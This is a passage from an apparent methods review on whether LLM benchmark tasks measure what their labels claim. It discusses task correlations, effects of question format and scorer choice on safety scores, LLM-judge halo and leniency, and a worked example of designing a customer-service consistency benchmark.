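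These results are tentative because 29 models are very few for estimating so many loadings. The analysis scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, gave similar groups. All three factors also correlated with model size, with comprehension correlating most strongly (0.70).

Kearns suspects that a factor like comprehension mostly reflects model size, and tested this on a much larger sample of 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems. After removing the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement, but much of it remained.

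Kearns then changed the factor analysis to let the factors depend on size and to allow for the limits of a multiple-choice scale. Scores on such a scale rarely fall far below guessing and can't exceed 100%, so the same gain in ability changes them less near either end. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

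Allowing for the limits of the scoring scale split one general ability into three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), even without including size. Accounting for size as well gave almost the same split, and those three factors still correlated with size. Kearns's version made smaller average errors than an existing method when predicting results on a new task, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. One apparently dominant ability can therefore be partly a product of the scoring scale, and designers should check for this before concluding that several tasks measure the same thing.

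### Agreement between DialogBench's tasks

Ou and colleagues didn't report how closely their twelve tasks agree, but they published every model's scores. The correlations below are new calculations from the scores of the 13 instruction-tuned models.

| Tasks compared | Dimensions | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference and knowledge-grounded response | Consistency and correctness | 0.98 | 0.76 |
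| Natural language inference and emotion detection | Both consistency | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Offensive detection and knowledge-grounded response | Safety and correctness | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Average of the 17 pairs with the same dimension | | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Average of the 49 pairs with different dimensions | | 0.70 | 0.87 |

In English, natural language inference and knowledge-grounded response put ten of the 13 models in exactly the same place. The squared differences in rank add up to only 6, so

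ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (13 × 168) = 0.98.

Both tasks require a model to compare a statement or reply with a text, which may explain why they agree. Natural language inference and emotion detection share a dimension, and their rankings have a correlation of 0.46. The squared differences in rank add up to 198, and Qwen-7B-Chat accounts for 81 of that. It came fourth on inference and last on emotion detection, where it scored below chance and may have had trouble with the answer format. Without Qwen, the correlation rises to 0.66.

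These are striking examples from 66 pairs, so the averages are a fairer summary. In English, two tasks that Ou and colleagues assigned to the same dimension agreed only slightly more on average than two from different dimensions, and in Chinese there was no difference.

Much of the agreement between tasks comes from large differences in the models' overall quality. GPT-4 was first on every task in both languages, while MOSS and Xwin were usually near the bottom. Without these three models and ChatGPT, the average correlation over all pairs of tasks falls from 0.70 to 0.31 in English and from 0.87 to 0.70 in Chinese. For the remaining nine models in English, the average is still almost the same for pairs within a dimension (0.32) as for pairs across dimensions (0.30).

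With only 13 models, each correlation is very uncertain. The true value could be between about −0.1 and 0.8 for English, where the measured correlation is 0.46, and between about 0.5 and 0.95 for Chinese, where it is 0.84. The two languages may therefore not differ at all. These ranges are also too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when several were built on versions of LLaMA.

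The figures are good evidence that DialogBench's labels didn't separate these models' scores. They can't show whether this was because of general ability, skill at multiple-choice questions or GPT-4 having written all the items. They also can't show whether the dimensions would separate for current models.

### Dimensions made of unrelated parts

Desai and colleagues acknowledge an important objection to judging tests by their agreement, which is that some useful scores add up measurements that need not correlate. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It gives 0 to 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. A weak correlation between skin colour and reflexes would not make the total a bad measure of a baby's condition, because the total is meant to combine different signs.

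With height, by contrast, if two tape measures disagree about who is tallest, at least one is wrong, because both are supposed to measure the same thing. Agreement between tasks is therefore a reasonable test for a dimension that works like height, but not for one that works like the Apgar score.

Safety is probably closer to the Apgar score. A model can protect private information and still insult people, and there is no obvious reason why training it to protect privacy should affect how often it insults people. So the low correlations between safety labels are not in themselves a fault. The same may be true of tasks within a broad label such as bias, which covers stereotypes in answers, unequal decisions about loans, and failure to treat groups differently when there is good reason to.

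Consistency could also be defined as a set of requirements. A designer might call a chatbot consistent only if it avoids contradictions, keeps to its persona and gives stable answers to reworded questions, even if these three abilities turn out to be unrelated.

But the objection doesn't excuse every weak correlation. Once a designer has named the parts, two tests of the same part should agree. Gender scores from different bias benchmarks hardly agreed, so either some of the benchmarks are faulty or "gender bias" is too broad. The objection also doesn't justify counting emotion detection as part of consistency. Doctors can explain why a newborn's breathing belongs in the Apgar score, and a designer needs a comparable reason for each task.

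A sum of unrelated parts also depends much more on which parts its designer includes. If five tests all measure the same ability, dropping one makes the score less precise but hardly changes its meaning. But if doctors dropped heart rate from the Apgar score, a baby with a dangerously slow pulse could get full marks. Similarly, a model that complies with harmful requests could get full marks for safety if no task tests for them, however well the remaining tasks agree.

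## How much of a score comes from the question format and the scorer?

A model's score depends on the questions, the answer format and the scorer, which can be a program, a person or an LLM judge. Desai and colleagues found that a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared label did, but their benchmarks also asked different questions. To separate the effect of the format from that of the questions, researchers have to give the same models the same questions in different formats.

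### The same questions with and without options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same 220 questions in two formats, multiple choice and open-ended. Higher is better in every row of the table, so the sycophancy row shows the share of answers that don't simply side with the user.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice (%) | Open answers (%) | Difference (points) |
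|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

In the sycophancy questions, a user expresses a strong opinion and asks for the model's view. Gringras suggests that models may agree less often in open answers because the agreeable option is no longer listed. Another possible reason is that open answers allow more positions. If a keen hunter asks whether hunting should be legal and the options are "yes" and "no", the model has to agree or disagree with the hunter. In an open answer it can set out both views, which a judge may accept as independent.

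On MMLU, every model scored 7 to 11 points lower without options. Options help when a model has only partly learned a fact, because it can pick out the right answer or rule out wrong ones. But three of the 50 open questions were faulty because they still referred to the missing options. Excluding those questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered in a single step.

The scorer changed along with the format, so these differences don't measure the effect of format alone. A program read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the open answers using a different rubric for each benchmark. A lenient judge could have raised the scores without any change in how the models behaved.

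On BBQ, 34 of the 600 multiple-choice answers failed, but only 5 of the 600 open ones did. If the models really failed 34 times in both formats, the judge must have been lenient enough to pass 29 of the 34 bad open answers, or 85%. For sycophancy, it would have had to pass about 30% of the bad answers, which is easier to believe.

Claude Opus 4.6 checked 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts. But if 29 bad answers had passed, a random sample of 30 passes would have missed all of them about 22% of the time. Opus was also one of the models under test. Gringras therefore treats each gap as a difference between two whole protocols, and says that a blinded human check would be stronger evidence. The same caution applies to DialogBench, which used only multiple choice. Open versions of its tasks might give higher or lower scores, and the direction could differ between dimensions.

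### When software removes the options

Before comparing formats, Gringras ran a larger experiment to test whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that organises the model's work, for example by giving it tools or having a second copy criticise its answers. Gringras collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, sycophancy, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench.

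Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average score by less than one point, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. In map-reduce, the model splits a task into smaller questions, answers each one separately, and combines the results. The smaller questions almost never included the answer options, so the model was in effect answering open questions and converting the results into a choice.

Gringras tested this explanation by putting the options back for 200 questions. Opus got 189 right without a scaffold, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce once the options were back. Three other models recovered 40–66% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The revised prompts also told the models to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped by itself.

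Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it lowered Opus's by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras nearly missed this result because of a labelling mistake. Before collecting the data, Gringras had publicly registered a plan to test sycophancy with 500 questions that turned out to be factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. A wrong answer to one of these shows a lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy.

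Gringras added real sycophancy questions and kept the old ones as a test of factual recall. On the old questions, the map-reduce scaffold raised Opus's score from 49.2% to 60.0%. If those questions had still been labelled as a sycophancy test, Gringras would have reported that the scaffold made Opus less sycophantic, although the real sycophancy questions suggested the opposite.

### Can an average rank models reliably?

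Gringras also examined whether an average over the four benchmarks gives a dependable ranking, using a statistic called the generalizability coefficient:

G = V(models) / (V(models) + V(error)).

V(models) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V(error) is the variance that remains in the averages because each model does unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks and scaffolds. If another researcher tested the same models with four other benchmarks and four other scaffolds of a similar kind, G is roughly the correlation we would expect between the two sets of averages.

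The estimate was 0.251. V(models) was about 0.00069, so V(error) must have been about 0.0021. Their square roots give standard deviations of 2.6 percentage points for lasting differences between the models and 4.5 for error, so the choice of tests affected the averages more than those differences did.

However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879. At 0, a model's average would give no information about how it would compare with the others on new benchmarks, while at 0.879 it would be a good guide. The data are compatible with both values, so no one can use them to justify releasing a model because of its average safety score, or to prove that such averages are worthless.

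The interval is wide mainly because only five models had complete results. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and is 0.37 with a method that can include the sixth model. Gringras calculates that using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to about 0.51. Testing more models would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the average more reliable.

### Five scorers for the same replies

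Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, changed the scorer while keeping the replies the same. A scorer here is the judge model plus its instructions, rubric and scale. They used five benchmarks of harmful requests, all with categories drawn from AI providers' usage policies. Thirteen open models answered each prompt once, and all five benchmarks' scorers marked every reply.

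The table shows how the scorers marked replies to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Judge model | Marked unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some kind of answer | ChatGLM2-6B | 97 |
| StrongREJECT | Answering specifically and convincingly | GPT-4o-mini | ≈45 |
| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | GPT-4o-mini | ≈35 |
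| HEx-PHI | Complying with a request that breaks policy (4 or 5 on a 5-point scale) | GPT-4o-mini | ≈29 |
| JailbreakBench | Giving specific harmful details | Llama-3-70B | ≈12 |

Suppose a model explains in general terms how data breaches expose private information. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer would probably mark the reply unsafe because the model answered the question, while the JailbreakBench scorer would probably pass it because it contains no usable details. Three of the scorers share a judge model and still differ by up to 16 points, so the judge model can't be the only cause of the differences.

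Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated the standard deviation of the unsafe rates when they swapped scorers but kept the prompts fixed, and again when they swapped prompts but kept the scorer fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155 for swapping scorers and 0.099 for swapping prompts. They call the difference suggestive because the sample is small and scorers had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models.

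Scorers for multiple-choice tests can also misread answers. Llama 4 often reasons at length and may mention several options before choosing one. When Gringras's program took the last answer in each response instead of an earlier one, Llama 4's accuracy on a set of BBQ questions rose from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a side experiment, another program read the word "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. This error widened the gap between two scaffolds to 48 points, and the gap shrank to 15 after Gringras fixed the program.

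### Agreement on fraud but not on privacy

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether different benchmarks agree about particular kinds of harm. Following Campbell and Fiske, they calculated two average rank correlations for each category of harm. The first is between different benchmarks' rankings for that category, and the second is between the rankings for that category and those for the other categories on the same benchmark.

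| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The same models mostly ranked safest on fraud across the benchmarks. For privacy, a benchmark's ranking was much closer to its own rankings for other harms than to another benchmark's privacy ranking, so a privacy score from one benchmark is a poor guide to the score from another.

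The comparison is demanding, because the shared scorer tends to raise the second correlation. Only four of the ten categories passed, three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, margins this small could easily be due to chance, but the gaps for privacy, hate and political campaigning are much larger. The high correlation between fraud and other harms suggests that fraud scores mostly reflect a general willingness to comply. Three of the models had been modified to suppress refusals, and such models tend to comply with harmful requests of every kind.

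Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that caused the most disagreement between scorers. Many were on the border between discussing a harm and assisting with it, such as a question about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Khan and Hadfield-Menell also matched the benchmarks' categories by name, so two benchmarks may have tested different things under "privacy".

### Do LLM judges keep qualities separate?

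When one LLM judge rates several qualities of a reply, as in SafeDialBench, the judge's overall assessment of the reply may affect every rating. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested older judges by damaging one quality of a text at a time. They used 18 kinds of change and asked human annotators which qualities each change should affect. In one example, a summary correctly reports that a man named Brian considers other tablet brands better than Apple. The altered version has him call Apple the best, which contradicts the source but leaves the grammar intact.

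When GPT-3.5 judged texts with changes like this, it lowered its scores for avoiding contradictions by 3.68 points on average, but it also lowered its grammar scores by 2.78. Putting sentences in the wrong order, which should harm coherence, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15. GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended faults but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Telling the judges to consider only the stated quality hardly helped.

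These judges are now obsolete, but later ones show similar patterns. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare models' replies to 500 difficult user queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, since a better model may well give answers that are both more correct and more complete. The close correlation between safety and style is harder to explain, and difficult everyday queries probably give a judge little evidence about safety.

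The judges' overall verdicts didn't always follow from their ratings either. The five ratings left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained, and up to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. The overall verdict a designer reports may therefore reflect something the rubric doesn't describe.

To avoid halo effects, designers can ask for each rating in a separate request, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses as its main method. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much this helps when judges score essays by Brazilian students on five parts of a rubric. It calculated how strongly the five scores still correlated after removing the influence of each essay's overall quality and each judge's severity. For six cheaper judges, the median correlation was 0.31 when one request asked for all five scores and 0.16 when each score had its own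 request.

When Feuer and colleagues had judges rate each criterion separately, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of models stayed the same. This can happen because rating criteria in separate requests can make the ratings of individual texts more distinct without changing which model does best on average.

Human raters may show at least as much halo as LLM judges. On two sets of English essays, Sunkavalli compared LLM judges with two trained people using the same rubric, and no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because an earlier comparison on different essays had suggested that LLM judges show more halo than people.

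### Severity and noise

Judges that rank work about equally well can still give very different scores. Sunkavalli's twelve judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores, but on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge's scores averaged 219 points higher than the harshest judge's. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the average score by 133 points. A developer who updated the judge between two releases could mistake such a drop for a decline in the model.

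Checking a judge's accuracy may not reveal changes in its leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models classify 600 answers as right or wrong. Design changes rarely affected accuracy, but more detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model shifted it by up to 56.1 points.

Two judges that are each 90% accurate can give the same model scores 20 points apart. Suppose the model gets 70 out of 100 questions right. One judge passes 10 bad answers, giving the model 80%, while the other fails 10 good ones, giving it 60%.

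The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the score. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that rewording them changed verdicts more than repeating the same request did, especially when the judge had to give a rating instead of choosing between answers.

Rerunning a judge with nothing else changed can still alter a result. According to *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a rerun at a temperature of 1.0 changes an average of 13.6 outcomes per 100 questions, which could reverse the order of models up to 10 points apart. But many of these changes cancel out. If they were independent and equally likely to help or harm a model, its score would typically move by less than four points, so reversals should be much more common between models only a few points apart.

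Adding questions reduces this kind of noise, but it can't correct a judge's preference for certain models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses the generalizability coefficient to show the limit. As the number of questions grows, the coefficient for a single judge approaches

V(models) / (V(models) + V(models × judge)),

where the last term is the variance that arises because judges differ in how they rate particular models. In one example, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77, at a coefficient of 0.75. With only one judge, no number of questions was enough to reach 0.80.

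### Which differences between models survive

Large differences in safety usually remain when the scorer changes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models under every combination of prompts and scorers, except those with the scorer that marked almost everything unsafe. Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest models, and two of the models with suppressed refusals were always among the four least safe. The ranks of models in the middle varied much more, and one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places.

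The evidence on format is thinner, but it points the same way. Llama 4 came last for sycophancy in both of Gringras's formats, whereas the order at the top changed:

| Sycophancy test | GPT-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Llama 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 70 questions | 57.1 | 42.1 | 15.0 |
| Open answers, same 70 questions | 60.0 | 75.0 | 29.3 |
| Multiple choice, main study | 42.5 | 49.0 | 11.0 |

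Gringras cites the first two rows as evidence that a change of protocol can reorder models. But Opus also led on multiple choice in the main study, which used about 500 questions, so GPT-5.2's lead may have depended on which 70 questions it answered. Their unequal gains are more convincing evidence, because switching from multiple choice to open answers on the same questions raised Opus's score by 33 points and GPT-5.2's by only 3.

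Changing the question format can shrink a small lead to a few answers. On BBQ, the best and worst of the five models were 6.7 points apart with multiple-choice questions and 2.5 points apart, or 3 answers out of 120, with open-ended questions.

A score's absolute level is even less likely to carry over. The same replies can be rated 12% or 97% unsafe depending on the scorer, so unsafe rates from two benchmarks are comparable only if both used the same scorer. Rankings for contextual harms such as privacy don't carry over well either.

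Close comparisons between leading models are especially unreliable when LLM judges give ratings. *Ask Which, Not How Good* reports a median published improvement of 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the smallest difference that each benchmark could reliably detect was between 0.41 and 1.24 points. Differences between ten current frontier models accounted for only 1.9–4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of questions, so a different judge could easily change which model ranks first.

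## How can a designer check the mapping and report the scores?

Most benchmark designers define what they want to measure, but far fewer show that their tasks measure it. To find out how common each practice is, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, the latest from 2024. They found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts reviewed those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

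| What the papers did | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they measured | 78.2 |
| Used a contested definition (share of those with a definition) | 47.8 |
| Offered some evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar qualities | 35.2 |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0 |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks resembled real work. The figures are also approximate, since two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many that developers report.

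Many designers also took test items from whatever datasets were at hand, which is called convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues write that 12.3% of the papers relied on it entirely and "another 27.0%" in part, but elsewhere they give 27.0% as the total, so the true share is either 27% or 39%. They give AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, as an example of the risk. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how it handles harder numbers.

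Three of the review's eight recommendations directly concern choosing tasks. Designers should define the quality they want to measure, including what it excludes, and score its parts separately. They should also test any other skill a task requires, such as following an output format, so that they can tell when a model fails because it lacks that skill. Finally, they should sample items from the whole range of cases the score is supposed to cover.

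### Starting from the claim

Suppose an online shop for household appliances is choosing a model for its customer-service chatbot. The managers have seen chats in which the current chatbot gave Tuesday as the delivery day and later gave Thursday, so they ask a designer for a consistency score.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, advise deciding what a score must support before judging whether it is valid. They separate claims about a criterion, which someone can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which is abstract. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. For the shop, the possible claims might be:

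| Claim about a model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It contradicts itself in about 6% of chats like the shop's | The test chats cover the shop's usual topics, and the result holds for real customers |
| Customers will complain less about conflicting information | The same, plus evidence that test scores predict complaints |
| It is a consistent chatbot | All of this, plus evidence that different consistency tests agree and that they don't just measure something else |

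Salaudeen and colleagues examine a similar series of claims about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but poor evidence of general reasoning, because nobody has shown that the questions separate reasoning from memorised knowledge.

The shop should therefore prefer the claim about the rate of contradictions, which is also the one its managers care about. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests customer-service assistants with simulated customers, limits its claim in the same way. Its designers kept the cases and personalities for which the customer's behaviour had made a difference in a pilot, so they describe the scores as applying to those 132 cases, with customers who can influence the outcome, and not to customer service in general.

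Agreeing on a claim takes little more than a meeting or two. It becomes difficult when nobody knows who will use the score, as with a public leaderboard. The designer can then only state a narrow claim and warn readers against broader ones.

### Defining consistency and its parts

The designer might define a consistent chatbot as one that doesn't contradict its own statements in the chat, gives the same information however a customer words the question, and keeps to requirements that the customer has stated. The designer would then score each of these separately.

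The designer also has to define what doesn't count as inconsistency. If the warehouse changes a delivery date and the chatbot explains this, the new date isn't a contradiction. A chatbot that tells everyone they have 60 days to return a kettle, when the shop allows 30, is consistent but wrong, so the mistake belongs under correctness. Following the shop's procedures is also a separate quality. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) score it separately in *Beyond IVR*, and found that software that kept track of the policy for the model let GPT-4o-mini outperform GPT-4o. The shop should therefore use the same software around every model it compares.

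Without these exclusions, readers could easily misunderstand the score. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), for example, uses "consistency" to mean that an assistant's claims agree with the output of the tools it used. For the shop, this would mean agreement with the order database, which the designer has just counted as correctness.

To check that the definition is clear, two staff members could label the same 50 chats independently. At 15 minutes a chat, this takes 25 hours in total. If they keep disagreeing about what the shop should want, more labelling won't help, but the designer can split the disputed part in two and report both scores.

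### Two formats for every part

Each part needs at least two tasks in different formats, and every part should use the same formats, as in Campbell and Fiske's design.

| Part | Short answer, scored by a program | Free replies, scored by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Own statements | Late in the chat, the customer asks for the delivery date as day and month; the program compares it with the date the chatbot gave earlier | The judge looks for contradictions throughout a twelve-turn chat |
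| Rewording | The chatbot answers a yes-or-no question about returns in five wordings | Five simulated customers ask about returns in their own words; the judge compares the information they receive |
| Customer's requirements | The chatbot picks one of four washing machines, only one of which fits the space the customer described | The chatbot recommends machines freely; the judge checks them against the customer's requirements |

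In all six tasks, the chatbot has to be consistent itself, not just recognise other people's contradictions. The requirements part resembles a test in *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which took constraints from real conversations and checked whether models kept to them. Accuracy fell as the conversations grew longer, even with a single constraint, and in some cases by more than 11%. The shop's test chats should therefore be as long as its real ones.

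The designer also adds a control task for general ability, in both formats. For example, models could answer questions about a page of the shop's terms included in the same message. This requires reading and following instructions but no memory of a conversation. If a consistency task ranks models in the same order as the control, it may be measuring little besides general ability.

Next, the designer checks the items before running any models. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, use LLM judges to check whether the expected behaviour in a customer-service test fits the customer's request and the company's policy. The judges also list which policy rules each request would break, which gives a measure of coverage:

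coverage = (rules that at least three tests try to break) / (all rules).

For the 50 airline tests in τ³-bench, a widely used hand-written benchmark, coverage was 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 46% with GPT-5.4. By either judge's scores, more than half the rules had fewer than three such tests. Only one person checked the judges' scores, on 50 generated tests, and the rank correlations (Kendall's, which is based on how many pairs of tests are in the same order) ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. The judges are therefore useful for finding suspicious items, but a person should decide which to remove. The appliance shop could use the same method to count how many tests concern delivery, prices, returns and repairs.

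Simulated customers need checking as well. In ToolTurns, a second step reviewed the simulated customer's messages for faults such as repetition or forgetting what the assistant had just said, and flagged 43% of them. When people compared the original and corrected versions of 120 messages, they preferred the correction 63% of the time.

### The pilot

The pilot shows whether the tasks rank models as the definition predicts, but it needs many models. If the true correlation is about 0.7, a pilot with 10 models could easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and one with 30 models an estimate anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.85.

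The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on which models are included. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, compared MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The correlation was 0.50 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188, a reversal they attribute to model size. The shop's designer should therefore include models of different sizes and from different developers, then recalculate the correlations for just the models the shop might buy.

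Free conversations account for most of the cost. Testing 30 models with 200 chats on each of the three judged tasks would take 18,000 chats. PersonaChatBench plans 1,452 conversations per model, since each of its 132 cases runs once with each of eight personalities and three times with a neutral customer. The repeated neutral runs show how much results vary when the case and customer stay the same. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) ran 100 complaint-handling scenarios five times with each of three models, and the average scores hardly changed. Individual chats can still vary a lot when averages are stable, so this check supports comparisons of averages only.

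Short-answer tasks take much less time to run. When Ou and colleagues ran DialogBench on open models, each task took 20 minutes to 2 hours on average. Adding a second judge also takes little extra work, because it can score the same saved chats, as when Khan and Hadfield-Menell had five scorers mark every reply.

Desai and colleagues have published the answers and scores of the models they tested, so a designer who runs a new test on some of the same models can compare the results with all their benchmarks without rerunning them. Their study took about 1,050 hours on H200 processors, or about 19 hours per single-turn benchmark.

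The shop can't run a pilot like this if it can only buy a finished chatbot from one supplier, because it would have nothing to correlate. Staff could still read a random sample of the chatbot's chats and count contradictions. That would support a claim about how often this chatbot contradicts itself, but not one about consistency in general.

### Keeping, renaming or dropping a task

Suppose the pilot with 30 models gives these invented correlations:

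| Part | Its two tasks | Its tasks and other parts' tasks in the same format | Its tasks and the control | Its two tasks, allowing for the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own statements | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Rewording | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Customer's requirements | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.66 | −0.22 |

The last column is the partial correlation, which estimates how closely two tasks A and B would agree among models that did equally well on the control C:

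partial correlation = (r(A,B) − r(A,C) × r(B,C)) / √((1 − r(A,C)²)(1 − r(B,C)²)).

For the tasks on the chatbot's own statements, this is (0.72 − 0.45 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.45²) = 0.65. Most of their agreement remains, so general ability doesn't explain it. But if more capable models really are more consistent, correcting for ability also removes some of the real agreement.

The tasks on own statements and rewording behave as the designer hoped. Tasks for the same part correlate more with each other than with tasks for other parts, even when those tasks share their format. The two tasks on customers' requirements correlate less with each other than with the control. With only 30 models, the designer shouldn't reject a task because of a small difference, but this one is large enough to investigate.

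The next step is to read the failures. Perhaps the customer gave the kitchen gap as 60 centimetres, while the widths of the four washing machines were in inches. A model might recall the gap correctly and still choose the wrong machine because it converted the units badly. The designer could give the widths in centimetres and run the task again. If the task's scores still tracked the control most closely, "product selection" would be a better name for it, and it shouldn't count towards consistency. Desai and colleagues' relabelling statistic can help test such a change of name.

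If both tasks are sound, they may measure different things. For example, remembering a requirement for one question is easier than keeping to it through a whole conversation. The designer can then report the scores under two narrower names.

The three parts, like the signs in the Apgar score, don't have to correlate. But if they don't correlate, an average won't show which part a model lacks.

Designers can also fool themselves by revising tasks until the correlations look right. Keeping ten models out of the pilot and testing the final tasks on them gives some protection, although a test on ten models can reveal only large problems. If the shop can try two or three chatbots on real customers, a better check is to see whether those with better scores contradict themselves less in live chats.

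### What an average hides

After choosing the tasks, the designer has to decide whether and how to combine their scores. DialogBench takes a plain average of its twelve tasks, so consistency, which has five tasks, counts five times as much as safety, which has one. Ou and colleagues don't say that they intended these weights.

Giving each dimension a quarter of the total reverses the order of two models on the English test:

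| | Share of the plain average | Baichuan2-13B-Chat | InternLM-Chat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4/12 | 80.99 | 80.40 |
| Coherence | 2/12 | 66.79 | 71.08 |
| Consistency | 5/12 | 65.19 | 58.90 |
| Safety | 1/12 | 42.73 | 64.43 |
| Plain average of the tasks | | 68.85 | 68.56 |
| Equal weight for each dimension | | 63.92 | 68.70 |

Equal weights here triple the influence of a single questionable task, offensive detection. Baichuan2 scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the English version. On the Chinese version, the two models' order reversed, with Baichuan2 scoring 71.33% and InternLM 45.62%. The new English ranking therefore depends mostly on a result that didn't hold in Chinese. The designers would have needed more safety tasks before giving safety a quarter of the total.

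Near-duplicate tasks can also distort an average. Sha and Zhao examined a public leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the average in effect counted the same information twice. Sha and Zhao estimate how many independent signals a set of tests provides with

effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the share of the variation in scores that one independent component accounts for. If three components account for 80%, 10% and 10%, the result is 1 / (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. For the six benchmarks it was 1.7. When Sha and Zhao drew weights at random, the leading model changed 38% of the time. The measure can only flag possible duplication, because random errors also make tests look more independent.

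### Explicit weights

Designers who want a single number can publish the weights they use to combine the scores. In ToolTurns, nine models help simulated users with 2,620 problems, each consisting of an initial request and two follow-ups. An LLM judge scores each conversation on five qualities, and Gholami and colleagues combine the scores with published weights. The main argument for this approach is that readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the result.

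A quality's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the models differ on it. The last column of the table shows each quality's weight multiplied by the gap between the best and worst models on it.

| Quality | Weight | Gap between best and worst | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.30 | 0.158 | 0.047 |
| Efficiency | 0.20 | 0.263 | 0.053 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
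| Consistency | 0.20 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | 0.339 | 0.034 |

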